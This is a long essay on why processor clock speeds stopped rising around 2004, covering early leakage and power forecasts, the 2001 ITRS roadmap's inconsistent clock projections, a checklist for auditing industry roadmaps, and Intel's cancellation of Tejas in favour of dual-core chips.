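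Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) gave a rough date for the leakage problem in a ten-year guide for chipmakers, which ran from 2.5-volt transistors with 0.25-micrometre channels to 1-volt transistors with channels under 0.1 micrometres. They expected standby power, which comes from leakage, to rise substantially relative to active power as the threshold voltage fell, so that designers would have to give up some performance or change their methods. In the faster of their two scenarios, power density rose fourfold. Chips did reach about 1 volt around 2004, with the leakage problem the guide had described.

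The guide forecast a sevenfold gain in speed over ten years, so it did not warn of a stall. But that gain is only about 21 percent a year, and clock speeds rose by about 47 percent a year between 1995 and 2002. Anyone who compared the two rates could see that more than half of the growth came from something other than better transistors.

### Forecasts with rates and dates

In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Shekhar Borkar (1999), the head of Intel's circuit research laboratory, extended the trends of Intel's own processors. He assumed that in each generation frequency would double, supply voltage would fall by 30 percent, chip area would grow by 25 percent, and switched capacitance per unit of area would grow by 30 to 35 percent. The product of these factors (2 × 0.7² × 1.25 × 1.3) is about 1.6, so power would grow by about 60 percent per generation even if voltage kept falling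 on schedule. Borkar projected that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or to about 10,000 if voltage stopped falling.

Leakage came on top of that. Borkar expected the off current per micrometre of transistor width to grow fivefold per generation and the total width on a chip to grow by half, so the leakage current would grow 7.5 times. Because the voltage would fall, leakage power would grow only about fivefold on a chip whose switching power stayed level. At that rate, leakage equal to 1 percent of switching power would reach 25 percent two generations later. Borkar counted two to three years per generation, so leakage could go from negligible to serious in four to six years.

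Borkar considered 100 to 200 watts a realistic target. Chips already used 100 watts, and with power growing 1.6 times per generation, they would reach 200 in about a generation and a half, or three to four and a half years. By about the end of 2003, then, frequency, chip size or the number of active transistors had to stop growing at its old rate, but Borkar did not single out frequency. He proposed limiting chip size and continuing to lower both the supply and threshold voltages, although he knew that a lower threshold voltage meant more leakage.

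Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues at the University of Texas (2000), in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, simulated a high-performance processor on 18 benchmark programs across seven manufacturing generations, from 250 nanometres in 1997 to 35 nanometres, which they expected in 2014. They tested three clock speeds: 16 FO4 delays per cycle, 8 FO4 delays per cycle, and the speed in the industry roadmap, which eventually fell below 6 FO4 delays per cycle.

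Wires were the main difficulty in their model. A wire's resistance rises as it gets thinner, so wires slow down relative to the gates they connect. At 35 nanometres and 8 FO4 delays per cycle, a signal could reach less than 0.4 percent of the chip's area in one cycle. To cope, the researchers either kept each part of the processor the same size and let it take more cycles, or shrank it until it was fast enough. The best combination of clock speed and strategy improved performance 7.4-fold over 17 years, or 12.5 percent a year. At the historical rate of 55 percent a year, the gain would have been 1,720-fold. They concluded that growth in clock speed would soon have to fall from 50 percent a year to between 12 and 17 percent.

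A forecaster could have dated this slowdown from the paper's figures. Agarwal and colleagues counted 53 FO4 delays per cycle in Intel's chip of 1992 and 15 in its chip of 2000. They expected 8 to be difficult and fewer than 8 perhaps impossible, so deeper pipelines could raise clock speed by only another factor of 15/8, or about 1.9. Deeper pipelines had been adding 15 to 20 percent a year to clock speed. At that pace, the remaining gain would run out in three and a half to four and a half years, in 2003 or 2004.

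The paper's predicted date is right partly by luck. By the same conversion, the 2-gigahertz Pentium 4's clock cycle was already slightly shorter than 8 FO4 delays in August 2001. The paper also attributes the slowdown to pipelines and wires, but Intel stopped raising clock speeds because of power. The accuracy of its clock table is also partly luck. The 8-FO4 column gives 3.5 gigahertz for 2005 and the 16-FO4 column gives 5 gigahertz for 2014. Both are close to the actual speeds, but a forecaster would have had to switch columns between those years to get both right.

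### The hot-chip speech and its audience

The best-known warning came from Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's head of architecture, at a conference of chip engineers in San Francisco on 5 February 2001. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Gelsinger said that if designs didn't change, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2010, and as much as the sun's surface by 2015. He admitted that Intel had sacrificed efficiency for clock speed by deepening its pipelines, and doubted that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip.

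The written version, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), gives the reasoning. If transistor counts and frequency kept doubling every two years while the supply voltage fell only "meagerly", power would become prohibitive before 2008. Gelsinger proposed remedies that included putting several processors on one chip. Yet the paper ends by predicting that a processor in 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Starting from 1 gigahertz in 2000, that is growth of 35 to 40 percent a year, only slightly slower than doubling every two years.

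Intel's engineers had reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989 they extrapolated from twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz, which seemed bold at the time. By March 2000, Intel was selling a 1-gigahertz chip. Gelsinger cites this as evidence that the company had badly underestimated itself.

Other engineers at the conference were not alarmed. The next day, speakers presenting chips from Sun and IBM joked about Gelsinger's warning, which The Register's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001) called "dystopian hyperbole". Two months later, Corcoran (2001) reported that the most powerful processors could use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 if designers changed nothing. Actual processors used far less. Intel's third-generation Itanium, a big server chip described by Collins (2003), produced 130 watts of heat from 310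 square millimetres.

Even so, the warning pointed to a real problem. The Itanium's 130 watts come to 42 watts per square centimetre, already close to the 50 that the roadmap projected for affordable cooling in 2016. A projection of 1,000 watts "if nothing changes" is a good reason to expect change, even though it is a poor forecast of power. The forecaster still has to work out which term in the power equation will depart from its trend. Frequency was a plausible candidate in 2001, because Gelsinger and others were already proposing ways to use more transistors without a faster clock, and nobody was proposing to stop adding transistors.

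By October 2003, *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law* (Borkar, 2003) had reversed the advice of four years earlier. Leakage was approaching half of total power, and Borkar wrote that lowering the supply voltage past this point made no sense. Voltage would have to stop falling, or nearly stop, at about 1 volt. Beyond 90 nanometres, doubling the logic on a chip every generation would produce several hundred watts of leakage. Switching power would also become prohibitive, even if frequency rose by only 40 percent per generation and voltage still fell by 15 percent. On those assumptions, switching power still grows by about 40 percent per generation.

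This warning was specific enough to act on, but the fastest growth in clock speeds had already ended in late 2002. Intel did not cancel its next round of faster chips until 2004.

### The red brick wall

Meanwhile, the industry's official alarm was about a different limit. The tables in its roadmap, the ITRS, list what manufacturers will need in each future year, and a colour shows whether anyone knows how to provide it. According to Semiconductor Digest, white in the 1999 edition meant that solutions existed, yellow that companies were pursuing them, and red that nobody knew of any. Red cells filled so much of the later columns that people called them the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition warned that the wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition changed the date to "as early as 2003".

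Transistors kept shrinking, and Intel was making 90-nanometre chips by 2004 and 45-nanometre chips by the end of 2007. While the 2001 edition was in preparation, Doering, a Texas Instruments fellow, said that the industry had solved a few of the red problems and that most remained. Design & Reuse reports that in some cases the contributors had moved the roadblock to a date at least a year later because they thought there was more time.

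Red was a weak warning because it covered two very different situations. The 2001 edition explains that some red values would eventually be reached, perhaps late, although the industry had little confidence in any method proposed so far. Others would never be reached, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. Kahng instead defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development, which made the wall partly a list of things to fund.

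Readers could also make the opposite mistake. The 2001 edition says they tended to treat any number on the roadmap as certain to be reached, whatever its colour.

### How engineers got past the gate-oxide limit

The insulating layer under the gate was one of the problems without a proven solution, and in 2001 it looked at least as hopeless as the threshold voltage. Over thirty years, manufacturers had thinned the silicon dioxide from 100 nanometres to 1.2, or about five atoms, according to *Intel's Breakthrough in High-K Gate Dielectric Drives Moore's Law* (2004). Electrons were already tunnelling through the layer, and it had few atoms left to remove. Intel stopped thinning it between the 90- and 65-nanometre generations, as its engineers recounted in IEEE Spectrum (2007).

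The solution was an insulator with a higher dielectric constant, which could be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel. That control depends on the capacitance between them, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* puts the constant of the new material, probably derived from hafnium oxide, at six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. At six times, a layer 7.2 nanometres thick gives the gate as much control as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide and lets far fewer electrons through. Intel planned to use part of this margin for speed. Holt (2005), *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a talk by the head of Intel's manufacturing technology, lists 60 percent more capacitance and a more than hundredfold cut in leakage through the gate.

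Intel spent about five years looking for the insulator, which also required a metal gate in place of the traditional silicon one. Intel (2003) announced in November of that year that it had identified both materials, and the first processors to use them followed four years later. *The High-k Solution*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), calls the change the first big redesign of the transistor since the late 1960s. Success was not assured. The article describes the search for gate metals as "full of dead ends", and Intel committed its whole next generation of processors to the change before it had a working test chip at the final dimensions.

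Still, a forecaster in 2002 could have known what the remedy would be and roughly when to expect it. Kahng presented the roadmap that June, with high-k insulators expected in 2005 for low-power chips and in 2007 or later for fast ones. Intel released its first fast chips with these insulators in 2007.

Slow wires also limited chips less than engineers had feared. Borkar said in 2003 that people had always expected wires to hold back performance, but argued that if power was the real limit, blocks of logic would stay small and their wires short. *The Revolution Inside the Box*, in Communications of the ACM, recalls that in 2000 architecture researchers expected ever faster clocks and worried about signals that would take tens of cycles to cross a chip. Power limits ended the rise in clock speeds before designers had to solve that problem.

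### Four signs and how early they appeared

In 2001, the leakage that later ended voltage scaling looked much like the leakage through the gate oxide. Both were exponentially growing side effects of making transistors faster, and both involved something that would not shrink. But only the gate oxide had a named replacement under development.

| Sign | In print, for the clock-speed case | Lead time before 2004 | Where the same sign misled |
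|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that cannot scale | 1974 | 30 years | Gate oxide five atoms thick |
| A side cost growing exponentially | 1995 in words, 1999 with a rate | 9 or 5 years | Current through the gate oxide |
| Gains bought from another budget | 1999 | 5 years | Rising chip power since the 1980s |
| No candidate replacement | 2001 | 3 years | The red brick wall |

A quantity that cannot scale is the earliest warning of a limit, but it doesn't show when the limit will be reached. The warning is misleading when the quantity is only a means to something else, as oxide thickness was a means to capacitance. Forecasters can test the warning by asking whether another material or layout could do the same job. This was possible for oxide thickness but not for the thermal voltage, which governs leakage in any transistor that relies on an energy barrier, whatever its material.

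When a side effect grows exponentially, engineers can calculate when it will become a limit from its measured share and growth rate, assuming nobody finds a remedy. A hundredfold reduction, such as the one Holt expected from high-k insulators, cancels nearly three generations of fivefold growth. Some financial costs also turn out to be affordable. Contributors to the 2001 roadmap found it hard to imagine how the industry could pay for another 15 years of rising factory costs, but manufacturers kept building more expensive factories.

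The warning sign that is easiest to read too much into is a gain that uses up another limited resource, such as power or chip area. Gelsinger attributed a factor of 13 in the previous decade's 50-fold frequency growth to the manufacturing process and a factor of 4 to processor design. By a rule of thumb named after Intel's Fred Pollack, a new design delivered about 1.4 times the performance of the old one in the same process but took twice the area. Yet chips had been using more power since the 1980s without any slowdown in clock speed growth, so a forecaster who treated rising power as a warning would have raised the alarm about 15 years too soon. The sign is useful only with an estimate of the limit on power, such as Borkar's 200 watts, and that limit depends on what buyers will pay for cooling.

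Of the four, the lack of a replacement best separated the two kinds of leakage, but it needs careful wording. "No proven solution" described most of the red brick wall, including high-k insulators, and engineers solved many of those problems anyway. "No candidate that could be ready in time" is a stricter test. High-k insulators took about nine years from the start of Intel's research to the first product, even though the engineers knew from the outset what property they needed. In 2001 the roadmap stated that it was becoming necessary to investigate devices that might replace CMOS, and noted that CMOS itself grew out of research begun in the 1940s. A device still under investigation in 2001 would not be ready by 2004 to keep clock speeds rising.

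Holt's talk of August 2005 shows how this sign can be missed. Holt called the industry's power challenges "neither new nor fundamental" and listed what chipmakers had relied on in each decade: bipolar transistors in the 1960s, early MOS circuits in the 1970s, CMOS in the 1980s and voltage scaling in the 1990s. The entry for the 2000s is "Power efficient scaling/design", which is neither a new device nor a new source of large savings. Pedram (2006) reviewed the exotic alternatives, including carbon nanotubes and single-electron transistors, and found no credible candidate.

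Outsiders can also misread this sign because they can't see the work being done in the laboratories. Physics Today noted that manufacturers were keeping their recipes secret even after high-k chips went into production.

### What a forecaster could have written at the time

These signs come from a single stall and a handful of alarms, so it is unsurprising that they fit. They are also easier to find once you know which papers to read. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, which reviews the roadmaps with forecasting in mind, found it hard to tell from them whether the industry had understood the implications, and had to draw on a lot of other literature. Optimists also had a good record. As Holt reminded his audience, Gordon Moore was already asking in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip.

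None of the warnings predicted that clock speeds would level off. The lowest growth rate that Agarwal and colleagues projected was 12 percent a year. From late 2004 to 2024, Intel's top desktop speed rose by about 2.5 percent a year, even counting speeds that modern chips reach only briefly.

It is fairer to judge warnings by the evidence published at the time. At the end of 1999, Borkar's figures supported a forecast that the power budget would run out around 2003 and that leakage would become serious at about the same time. They gave little reason to expect that chipmakers would have to limit frequency rather than chip size.

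By mid-2002, forecasters had good reason to expect clock speed growth to slow sharply. Agarwal and colleagues had shown that deeper pipelines could contribute little more, and Kahng was telling students that clock frequency would no longer double with each generation. A careful forecaster could have given better than even odds that clock speed growth would fall below 20 percent a year by 2005. They could also have discounted the alarm about gate oxide, since the roadmap gave a date for its replacement.

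The case for expecting a near-complete stop came only in October 2003, when Borkar wrote that voltage scaling was about to end. With the voltage fixed, denser chips run hotter even at a constant frequency. Given the limit on affordable cooling, readers could have concluded that almost no power was left for faster clocks. They therefore had about three years' notice of the slowdown before the middle of 2005, but only about one year's notice of the stop.

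## Checking a roadmap against its own assumptions

Until late 2007, the industry's official roadmap, the ITRS, still projected steep growth in clock speeds, so anyone who relied on it had no warning of the slowdown. The 2001 edition is a good one to check because it lists voltages, leakage and power limits as well as clock speeds. With simple arithmetic, a reader at the time could have found that these figures were inconsistent.

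### Scoring the 2001 forecast

The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) gives a clock speed for every year to 2007, and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. The table compares five of these figures with the rated speeds of Intel desktop processors.

| Year | Forecast | Intel processor | Rated speed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.99 GHz | Pentium 4 570 | 3.8 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.74 GHz | Core 2 Extreme QX6850 | 3.0 GHz | 2.2 |
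| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | Core i7 | 3.33 GHz | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | Core i7-4770K | 3.5 GHz | 5.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | Core i7-6700K | 4.0 GHz | 7.2 |

Some server chips ran faster than these, but the forecast was too high for them as well. Its figure for 2016 was 4.6 times even Intel's 2024 peak of 6.2 gigahertz. Because actual speeds barely changed after 2004, the error grew by about 17 percent a year, almost as fast as the forecast itself.

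The forecast was most accurate in 2004, just as growth stopped. Before that it had been too low. The roadmap listed 1.7 gigahertz for 2001, but Intel was selling a 2-gigahertz chip in August of that year. It listed 2.3 gigahertz for 2002, and Intel was selling a 3.06-gigahertz chip that November. The 1999 edition had forecast 2.1 gigahertz for 2001, and Design & Reuse reported that chipmakers were reaching it. Anyone who judged the roadmap by its record would have thought it reliable, or even too cautious.

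The editions don't all measure clock speed the same way. The 2001 table lists the "on-chip local clock", which depends on how fast a block of circuits can finish its own work. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), earlier models had included wire delays in the path that sets the clock. The 2001 model left them out because designers had begun to divide long wires into pipeline stages, which let a signal take several cycles to cross the chip. The roadmap's contributors changed the measure again in later editions, so it is risky to join the editions into one series. For 2001, though, the listed speed is close to processors' advertised speeds, so the comparison in the table is fair.

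### The gain the engineers removed and the gain they kept

The engineers behind these figures also wrote that clock speeds could not keep doubling. Kahng's presentation of June 2002 reproduces the table, up to 28.8 gigahertz, but includes the line "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node", where a node is a manufacturing generation. Rebuilding the table from its parts shows that the two are consistent.

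The ITRS equates one FO4 delay with roughly 14 times CV/I, the charge a transistor has to move divided by the current it supplies. Kahng's device table puts CV/I at 1.63 picoseconds in 2001, which makes an FO4 delay about 23 picoseconds. A 1.684-gigahertz clock has a cycle of 594 picoseconds, or 26 FO4 delays. The same calculation gives 16 for 2005 and about 16 for every later year in the table.

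The engineers removed the gain from shorter pipeline stages, but only after 2005, and they kept the gain from faster transistors. In the table, clock speed rises 17-fold between 2001 and 2016, with a factor of 10.2 coming from faster transistors and 1.7 from less logic per cycle. If clock speeds had kept doubling every generation, they would have reached 54 gigahertz in 2016, after five more generations. Ending the pipeline gain cut that forecast by a factor of 1.9, but an accurate forecast needed to cut it by a factor of about 13.

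The tenfold gain from transistors was based on a target, not an independent estimate of what transistors could do. According to Kahng, the goal for fast chips was to keep transistor speed rising at its historical rate of about 17 percent a year. Device engineers then worked out the voltages and currents this would take. *System Drivers* acknowledged that past trends in clock frequency had become requirements for future transistors. The reasoning was partly circular because past clock speeds set the target for transistors, and that target set the forecast for clock speeds.

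The forecast also assumed that designers would turn all the extra transistor speed into a faster clock, which they stopped doing after 2004.

### What the transistors would have had to do

The 17 percent was a goal, so a reader had to ask whether transistors that met it could work. In Kahng's device table, the threshold voltage of fast transistors keeps falling, from 0.05 volts in 2007 to 0.021 in 2010 and 0.003 in 2013.

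Three millivolts is about a ninth of the thermal voltage at room temperature. A tenfold cut in current takes 80 to 100 millivolts, so lowering the gate voltage to zero would barely switch the transistor off, leaving more than 90 percent of the current that flows at the threshold.

The leakage figures in the same table show the same problem. Off-current rises a thousandfold, from 0.01 microamperes per micrometre of transistor width in 2001 to 10 in 2016, while on-current rises only from 926 to 1,507. A fast transistor in 2001 passed more than 90,000 times as much current when on as when off, but by 2016 the ratio would be about 150.

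Converting this to watts requires two more rows of the tables. The number of transistors on a high-performance chip rises from 276 million to 8.8 billion, or 32-fold, while the half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring wires, shrinks from 150 to 22 nanometres, or 6.8-fold. If transistor widths shrink in proportion to the half-pitch, the total width on the chip grows by a factor of 32/6.8, or 4.7. Leakage power per micrometre of width grows 333-fold, because the current rises a thousandfold while the supply voltage falls from 1.2 to 0.4 volts. Total leakage power therefore grows nearly 1,600-fold. If leakage made up 1 percent of a 130-watt chip's power in 2001, it would reach about 2,000 watts in 2016.

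Kahng's slides list two remedies: using the fastest transistors only where a chip needs them, and switching off idle blocks. If the fastest transistors made up a tenth of the total transistor width, they alone would leak about 200 of the 288 watts the roadmap allowed for the whole chip.

### Solving for the clock speed that fits

A second check uses the power equation and doesn't depend on leakage. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002), a summary by six of the roadmap's contributors, lists the clock speed, supply voltage and maximum allowed power in one table. Between 2001 and 2016, the supply voltage of fast chips falls from 1.1 to 0.4 volts (the 2001 value is slightly lower than Kahng's), and the power limit rises from 130 to 288 watts.

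If capacitance per transistor shrinks with the half-pitch, the chip's total capacitance grows 4.7 times. Clock speed rises 17-fold, and V² falls by a factor of 7.6. If the same share of the circuits switches in each cycle, switching power therefore grows by 4.7 × 17/7.6, or about 10.6 times. The power limit rises only 2.2 times, so the chip would exceed it almost fivefold even without leakage.

Instead of accepting the clock speed and calculating the power, a reader could have accepted the power limit and solved for the clock speed:

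| Year | Roadmap's clock speed | Clock speed that fits the power limit | Intel desktop chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 2.1 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.5 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3.33 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 4.6 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 6.0 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

From 2007 on, these results are much closer to the actual speeds than the roadmap's forecast was, but partly by luck. The calculation uses the roadmap's falling voltages, and voltages did not fall as forecast. With the supply held at 1 volt, it gives less than 1 gigahertz for 2016. Designers avoided such low speeds by reducing the share of the chip that switches at any moment, which the calculation holds constant. The calculated speed for 2004 is also far too low. The calculation is therefore better evidence that 28.8 gigahertz was out of reach than that 6 gigahertz was the right number.

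The roadmap's contributors knew about the gap. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues estimated that chips built with existing techniques would exceed the package's power limit more than 25-fold, up from 20-fold in *System Drivers*. They said the alternative was to put less logic on the chip or keep less of it active. But they listed the gap as a challenge in power management rather than lowering the clock forecast. Kahng's slides call for a 25-fold improvement by 2016.

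The same working group set the roadmap's figures for maximum clock frequency and total chip power, so the conflict did not arise because separate committees failed to coordinate. Kahng's paper on how the roadmap works lists both among the Design group's figures, and the ITRS's *Design* (2011) still makes that group responsible for both models ten years later.

### How long the correction took

The next editions did not lower the clock forecast. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) projects that a chip for handheld devices will reach 1.5 gigahertz in 2018, and that handheld chips will run at 5 to 10 percent of the speed of a full microprocessor. That implies a microprocessor speed of at least 15 gigahertz in 2018.

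The 2003 chapter properly audits only the handheld chip. It starts with the power that a battery allows, 0.1 watts, and then adds up what the planned circuits would draw in 2018, which is 1.27 or 1.39 watts depending on the type of transistor. It reports the difference as a "power management gap" and calculates how much of the chip would have to be memory, which draws less power than logic, to stay within the limit.

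One assumption about microprocessors became more optimistic. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) contrasts the 2001 edition's minimum of 16 FO4 delays per cycle with a later minimum of 12. Applying that change alone to the 2001 table would raise the forecast for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.0 gigahertz. The 2005 edition, published a year after Intel cancelled its next round of faster chips, still projected that clock speeds would rise with transistor speed, at about 17 percent a year.

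In 2007, according to Allan, the Design group reset the roadmap's clock speed for that year to 4.7 gigahertz and cut its projected growth to about 8 percent a year, which leads to 14.3 gigahertz in 2022. The 2007 edition was also the first to list the limit on a chip's total power as a separate reason for slower clocks. These corrections came three years after clock speeds stopped rising and five years after the slowdown of late 2002.

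Even the corrected forecast was too high. The 2008 and 2009 editions left it unchanged, at about 5.9 gigahertz for 2010. In March 2010, Allan showed engineers the forecast with a 3.33-gigahertz Core i7 marked on the same chart. The 2011 edition lowered the growth rate again, to about 4 percent a year, still above the actual rate of about 2.5 percent.

The forecast for supply voltage slipped in the same way. The 2001 edition expected fast chips to drop below 1 volt in 2005. EEJournal's *The Road Ahead*, on the 2008 update, reports that the contributors had just postponed this step by about five years, to 2020. The expected date had therefore slipped by fifteen years between 2001 and 2008. Even a reader who didn't understand transistors could see from this that the forecast had no reliable date for lower voltages.

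### Targets and predictions

The best defence of the roadmap is that its numbers were targets. The 2001 edition says it was compiled "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry would need to develop to stay on its historical trends. Equipment makers and materials suppliers had to start work years ahead. If they prepared for a trend that then slowed, they lost some money, but if they prepared for a slowdown that never came, they could lose the market, so it made sense for them to err on the high side.

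The contributors deliberately chose ambitious figures. For the 2000 update of the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the organising committee considered three schedules for shrinking transistors and built all the main tables on the "most aggressive" one. The ITRS summary of 2001 describes the main tables as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. Faster shrinking meant faster transistors, so the projected clock speeds were optimistic too.

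But the contributors also offered the document as a forecast. The foreword to the 2001 edition opens by saying that the roadmap predicts the industry's main trends over 15 years, and the introduction calls its contents a "best current estimate". Kahng lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the roadmap's unresolved tensions. The defence explains why the numbers were high, but they still can't be used as predictions.

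Clock speed is also an odd target. A supplier can work towards a thinner insulator or a narrower wire, but a processor's clock speed results from all the other rows in the table. The roadmap's figure for clock speed is therefore a prediction that holds only if the industry meets every requirement behind it. If there are five requirements, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being met on time, the chance that all five are is 33 percent.

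The roadmap also disregards commercial considerations for individual products, according to a notice at the front of the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007). Yet the limit that stopped clock speeds from rising was largely commercial, because it depended on how much cooling buyers would pay for.

A user should therefore read each headline figure as "this speed, if all these requirements are met", and then look for a more cautious case. Kahng showed one from the 2000 update, a scenario "without innovation" in which clock speed doubled only every six years after 2005. Its forecasts of 3.4 gigahertz for 2011 and 4.8 for 2014 look very accurate because it starts too low, at 1.2 gigahertz in 2003, when Intel was already selling chips at over 3. A forecaster who applied only its growth rate, about 12 percent a year, starting from 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, would have predicted 15 gigahertz for 2016, which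 is nearly four times too high. Even a publisher's pessimistic scenario needs checking.

### How to audit a roadmap

The same checks work on any industry or vendor roadmap that gives more than a headline number.

1. Define the headline number. Find out which product it describes, whether it is a peak or a sustained figure, and whether the definition has changed since the last edition.
2. Rebuild it from the other rows. If you can reproduce the number, you know which assumptions drive it. In the 2001 edition, nearly all the long-run growth came from one assumption about transistors.
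3. Ask where each growth rate came from. A rate taken from a measured limit or a working prototype is evidence, but one taken from the historical trend only repeats the trend.
4. Solve for the headline number from a limit the publisher accepts, such as power or price. If the result is far below the published figure, use it as a starting point and look for ways around the limit.
5. Find the most extreme requirement and compare it with a physical constant or a measured floor. If it falls below the floor, ask for a named replacement that could be ready in time.
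6. Compare editions. Pick one milestone and note how far its date has moved. If it slips by a year or more for each year that passes, ignore the date.
7. Work out what the publisher loses by being too high or too low. If being too low costs more, treat the figure as a ceiling.

Vendors often publish too little information for the second and fourth checks. A reader can then ask for the power, price and operating conditions behind the headline number. If the vendor won't supply them, the roadmap deserves little weight.

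## How the industry moved its plans from faster clocks to more cores

The 2001 roadmap that projected 28.8 gigahertz also assumed that microprocessors would have several cores. Kahng listed the reasons in 2002. Cores that share the work can each run at a lower frequency and voltage, which saves power overall. Designers can copy a finished core instead of designing new logic, and a chip with a spare core can still work if one core is defective. The roadmap also held chip sizes constant, at 140 square millimetres for desktops and 310 for servers, so designers would need a use for the extra transistors in each generation.

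The roadmap had therefore described multiple cores, the eventual replacement for faster clocks, three years before Intel adopted them for desktop computers. It listed lower frequency as an advantage of multiple cores, but the clock speeds in its tables still kept rising.

### Intel's plan for 10 gigahertz

Intel designed the Pentium 4 for high clock speeds and launched it at 1.5 gigahertz in November 2000. *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Hinton, Sager and colleagues, describes a main pipeline of 20 stages, twice as many as in the Pentium III. Intel aimed for a clock more than 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium III's in the same manufacturing process, and accepted that the processor would do less in each cycle. In the paper's example, a 50 percent increase in frequency raises performance by only 30 percent, because the processor completes 13 percent fewer instructions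 per cycle. The first version used 55 watts.

Paul Otellini, a senior Intel executive who became chief executive in 2005, told developers in August 2001 that the design would reach 10 gigahertz over its lifetime (Otellini, 2001, *Keynote Transcript*). The 2-gigahertz version had gone on sale the day before he spoke.

The forecast of ten gigahertz was plausible if power was no obstacle. That was five times the speed of the chip then on sale. Faster gates raised clock speed by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so on their own they would have needed almost five generations, or about ten years, to reach ten gigahertz. The 52-stage pipeline that Intel's Sprangle and Carmean proposed would have doubled the clock speed, reducing the time needed to fewer than three generations.

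Otellini's speech also described most of what Intel would do instead. He called gigahertz necessary but "not sufficient", and introduced Banias, a notebook processor that switched off parts it wasn't using. Future Itanium chips, Intel's line for large servers, could hold several cores. None of this sounded urgent, and Computerworld reported that Intel was emphasising other improvements largely because it had frequency "handled for the near future". In 2002, according to DVHardware, Otellini predicted that the next Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, would reach 5 gigahertz and its successor 6.

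Intel released Prescott in early 2004. It had moved from a 130-nanometre process to a 90-nanometre one and lengthened the pipeline to 31 stages, and both changes should have allowed a faster clock. Yet *Intel's New Weapon*, a Tom's Hardware review of the 2.8 to 3.2 gigahertz versions, noted that Intel was hesitating to ship one at 3.4 gigahertz, which the older Northwood design could already reach. *Prescott*, an article on Overclockers.com, collects Intel's datasheet power ratings, which give the heat that a computer's cooling system has to be able to remove.

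| Chip | Clock speed | Rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Northwood | 3.2 GHz | 82 W |
| Northwood | 3.4 GHz | 89 W |
| Prescott, first version | up to 3.4 GHz | 103 W |
| Prescott, revised | up to 3.2 GHz | 84 W |
| Prescott, revised | up to 3.6 GHz | 115 W |

At 3.4 gigahertz, the first Prescott was rated for 16 percent more power than the chip it replaced, although its transistors were a generation newer. In the revised version, raising the clock speed 12.5 percent, from 3.2 to 3.6 gigahertz, took 37 percent more power, so power use grew roughly as clock speed raised to the exponent 2.7. At that rate, the chip would have needed 150 watts at 4 gigahertz. This is a rough estimate, because each rating covers a range of chips and the design was still being revised. Further revisions brought Prescott to its top speed of 3.8 gigahertz, 24 percent short of Otellini's 5 gigahertz.

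### The cancellation

On 7 May 2004, eWeek reported that Intel had cancelled Tejas, the Pentium 4 planned for 2005, and Jayhawk, its counterpart for low-end servers. Intel moved the engineers to dual-core projects and said its whole line would include dual-core chips by the end of 2005. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* adds that the company brought its already planned dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months.

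Intel's explanations changed within a week. A spokesman, Bill Kircos, told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing problems, and that dual-core chips had progressed fast enough to make Tejas unnecessary. Otellini then told financial analysts that heat was the reason. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* quotes him as saying that Intel would have hit a power wall without this "right-hand turn," and that "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes a New York Times report that Intel also disbanded one of its most advanced design groups.

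Outsiders disagreed about how much power Tejas would have used. CRN reports around 100 watts, but Prescott already used that much. IT World Canada cites reports that both cancelled chips used more than Prescott. The higher estimate fits Otellini's remark better.

The two explanations are compatible. Gordon Haff, an analyst quoted in *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, thought Intel could most likely have overcome the engineering problems but had a workable alternative that was nearly ready. Tejas seems to have reached an economic floor. The chip might well have worked, but a faster clock had become a more expensive way to gain speed than a second core.

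Intel gave up on clock speed gradually. It first delayed its planned 4-gigahertz Prescott processor, then dropped it in October 2004. CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* reports that Intel moved the resources to its dual-core launch and other projects. That month, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, said in an interview that the company would build on its most power-efficient designs, use multiple cores, and "leave the speed game on the side" (Gibson, 2004, *Intels Barrett*).

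Intel (2005) announced in February that it had completed its first production runs of dual-core desktop chips and had more than ten multi-core projects under way. It began selling the chips in April, eleven months after cancelling Tejas. They still used the Pentium 4 design, which Intel replaced in July 2006 with the Core 2, a descendant of the notebook line that began with Banias. The Core 2 had 14 pipeline stages instead of 31, and its lower clock speed accounts for the drop in the record for that year.

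### Companies that moved earlier

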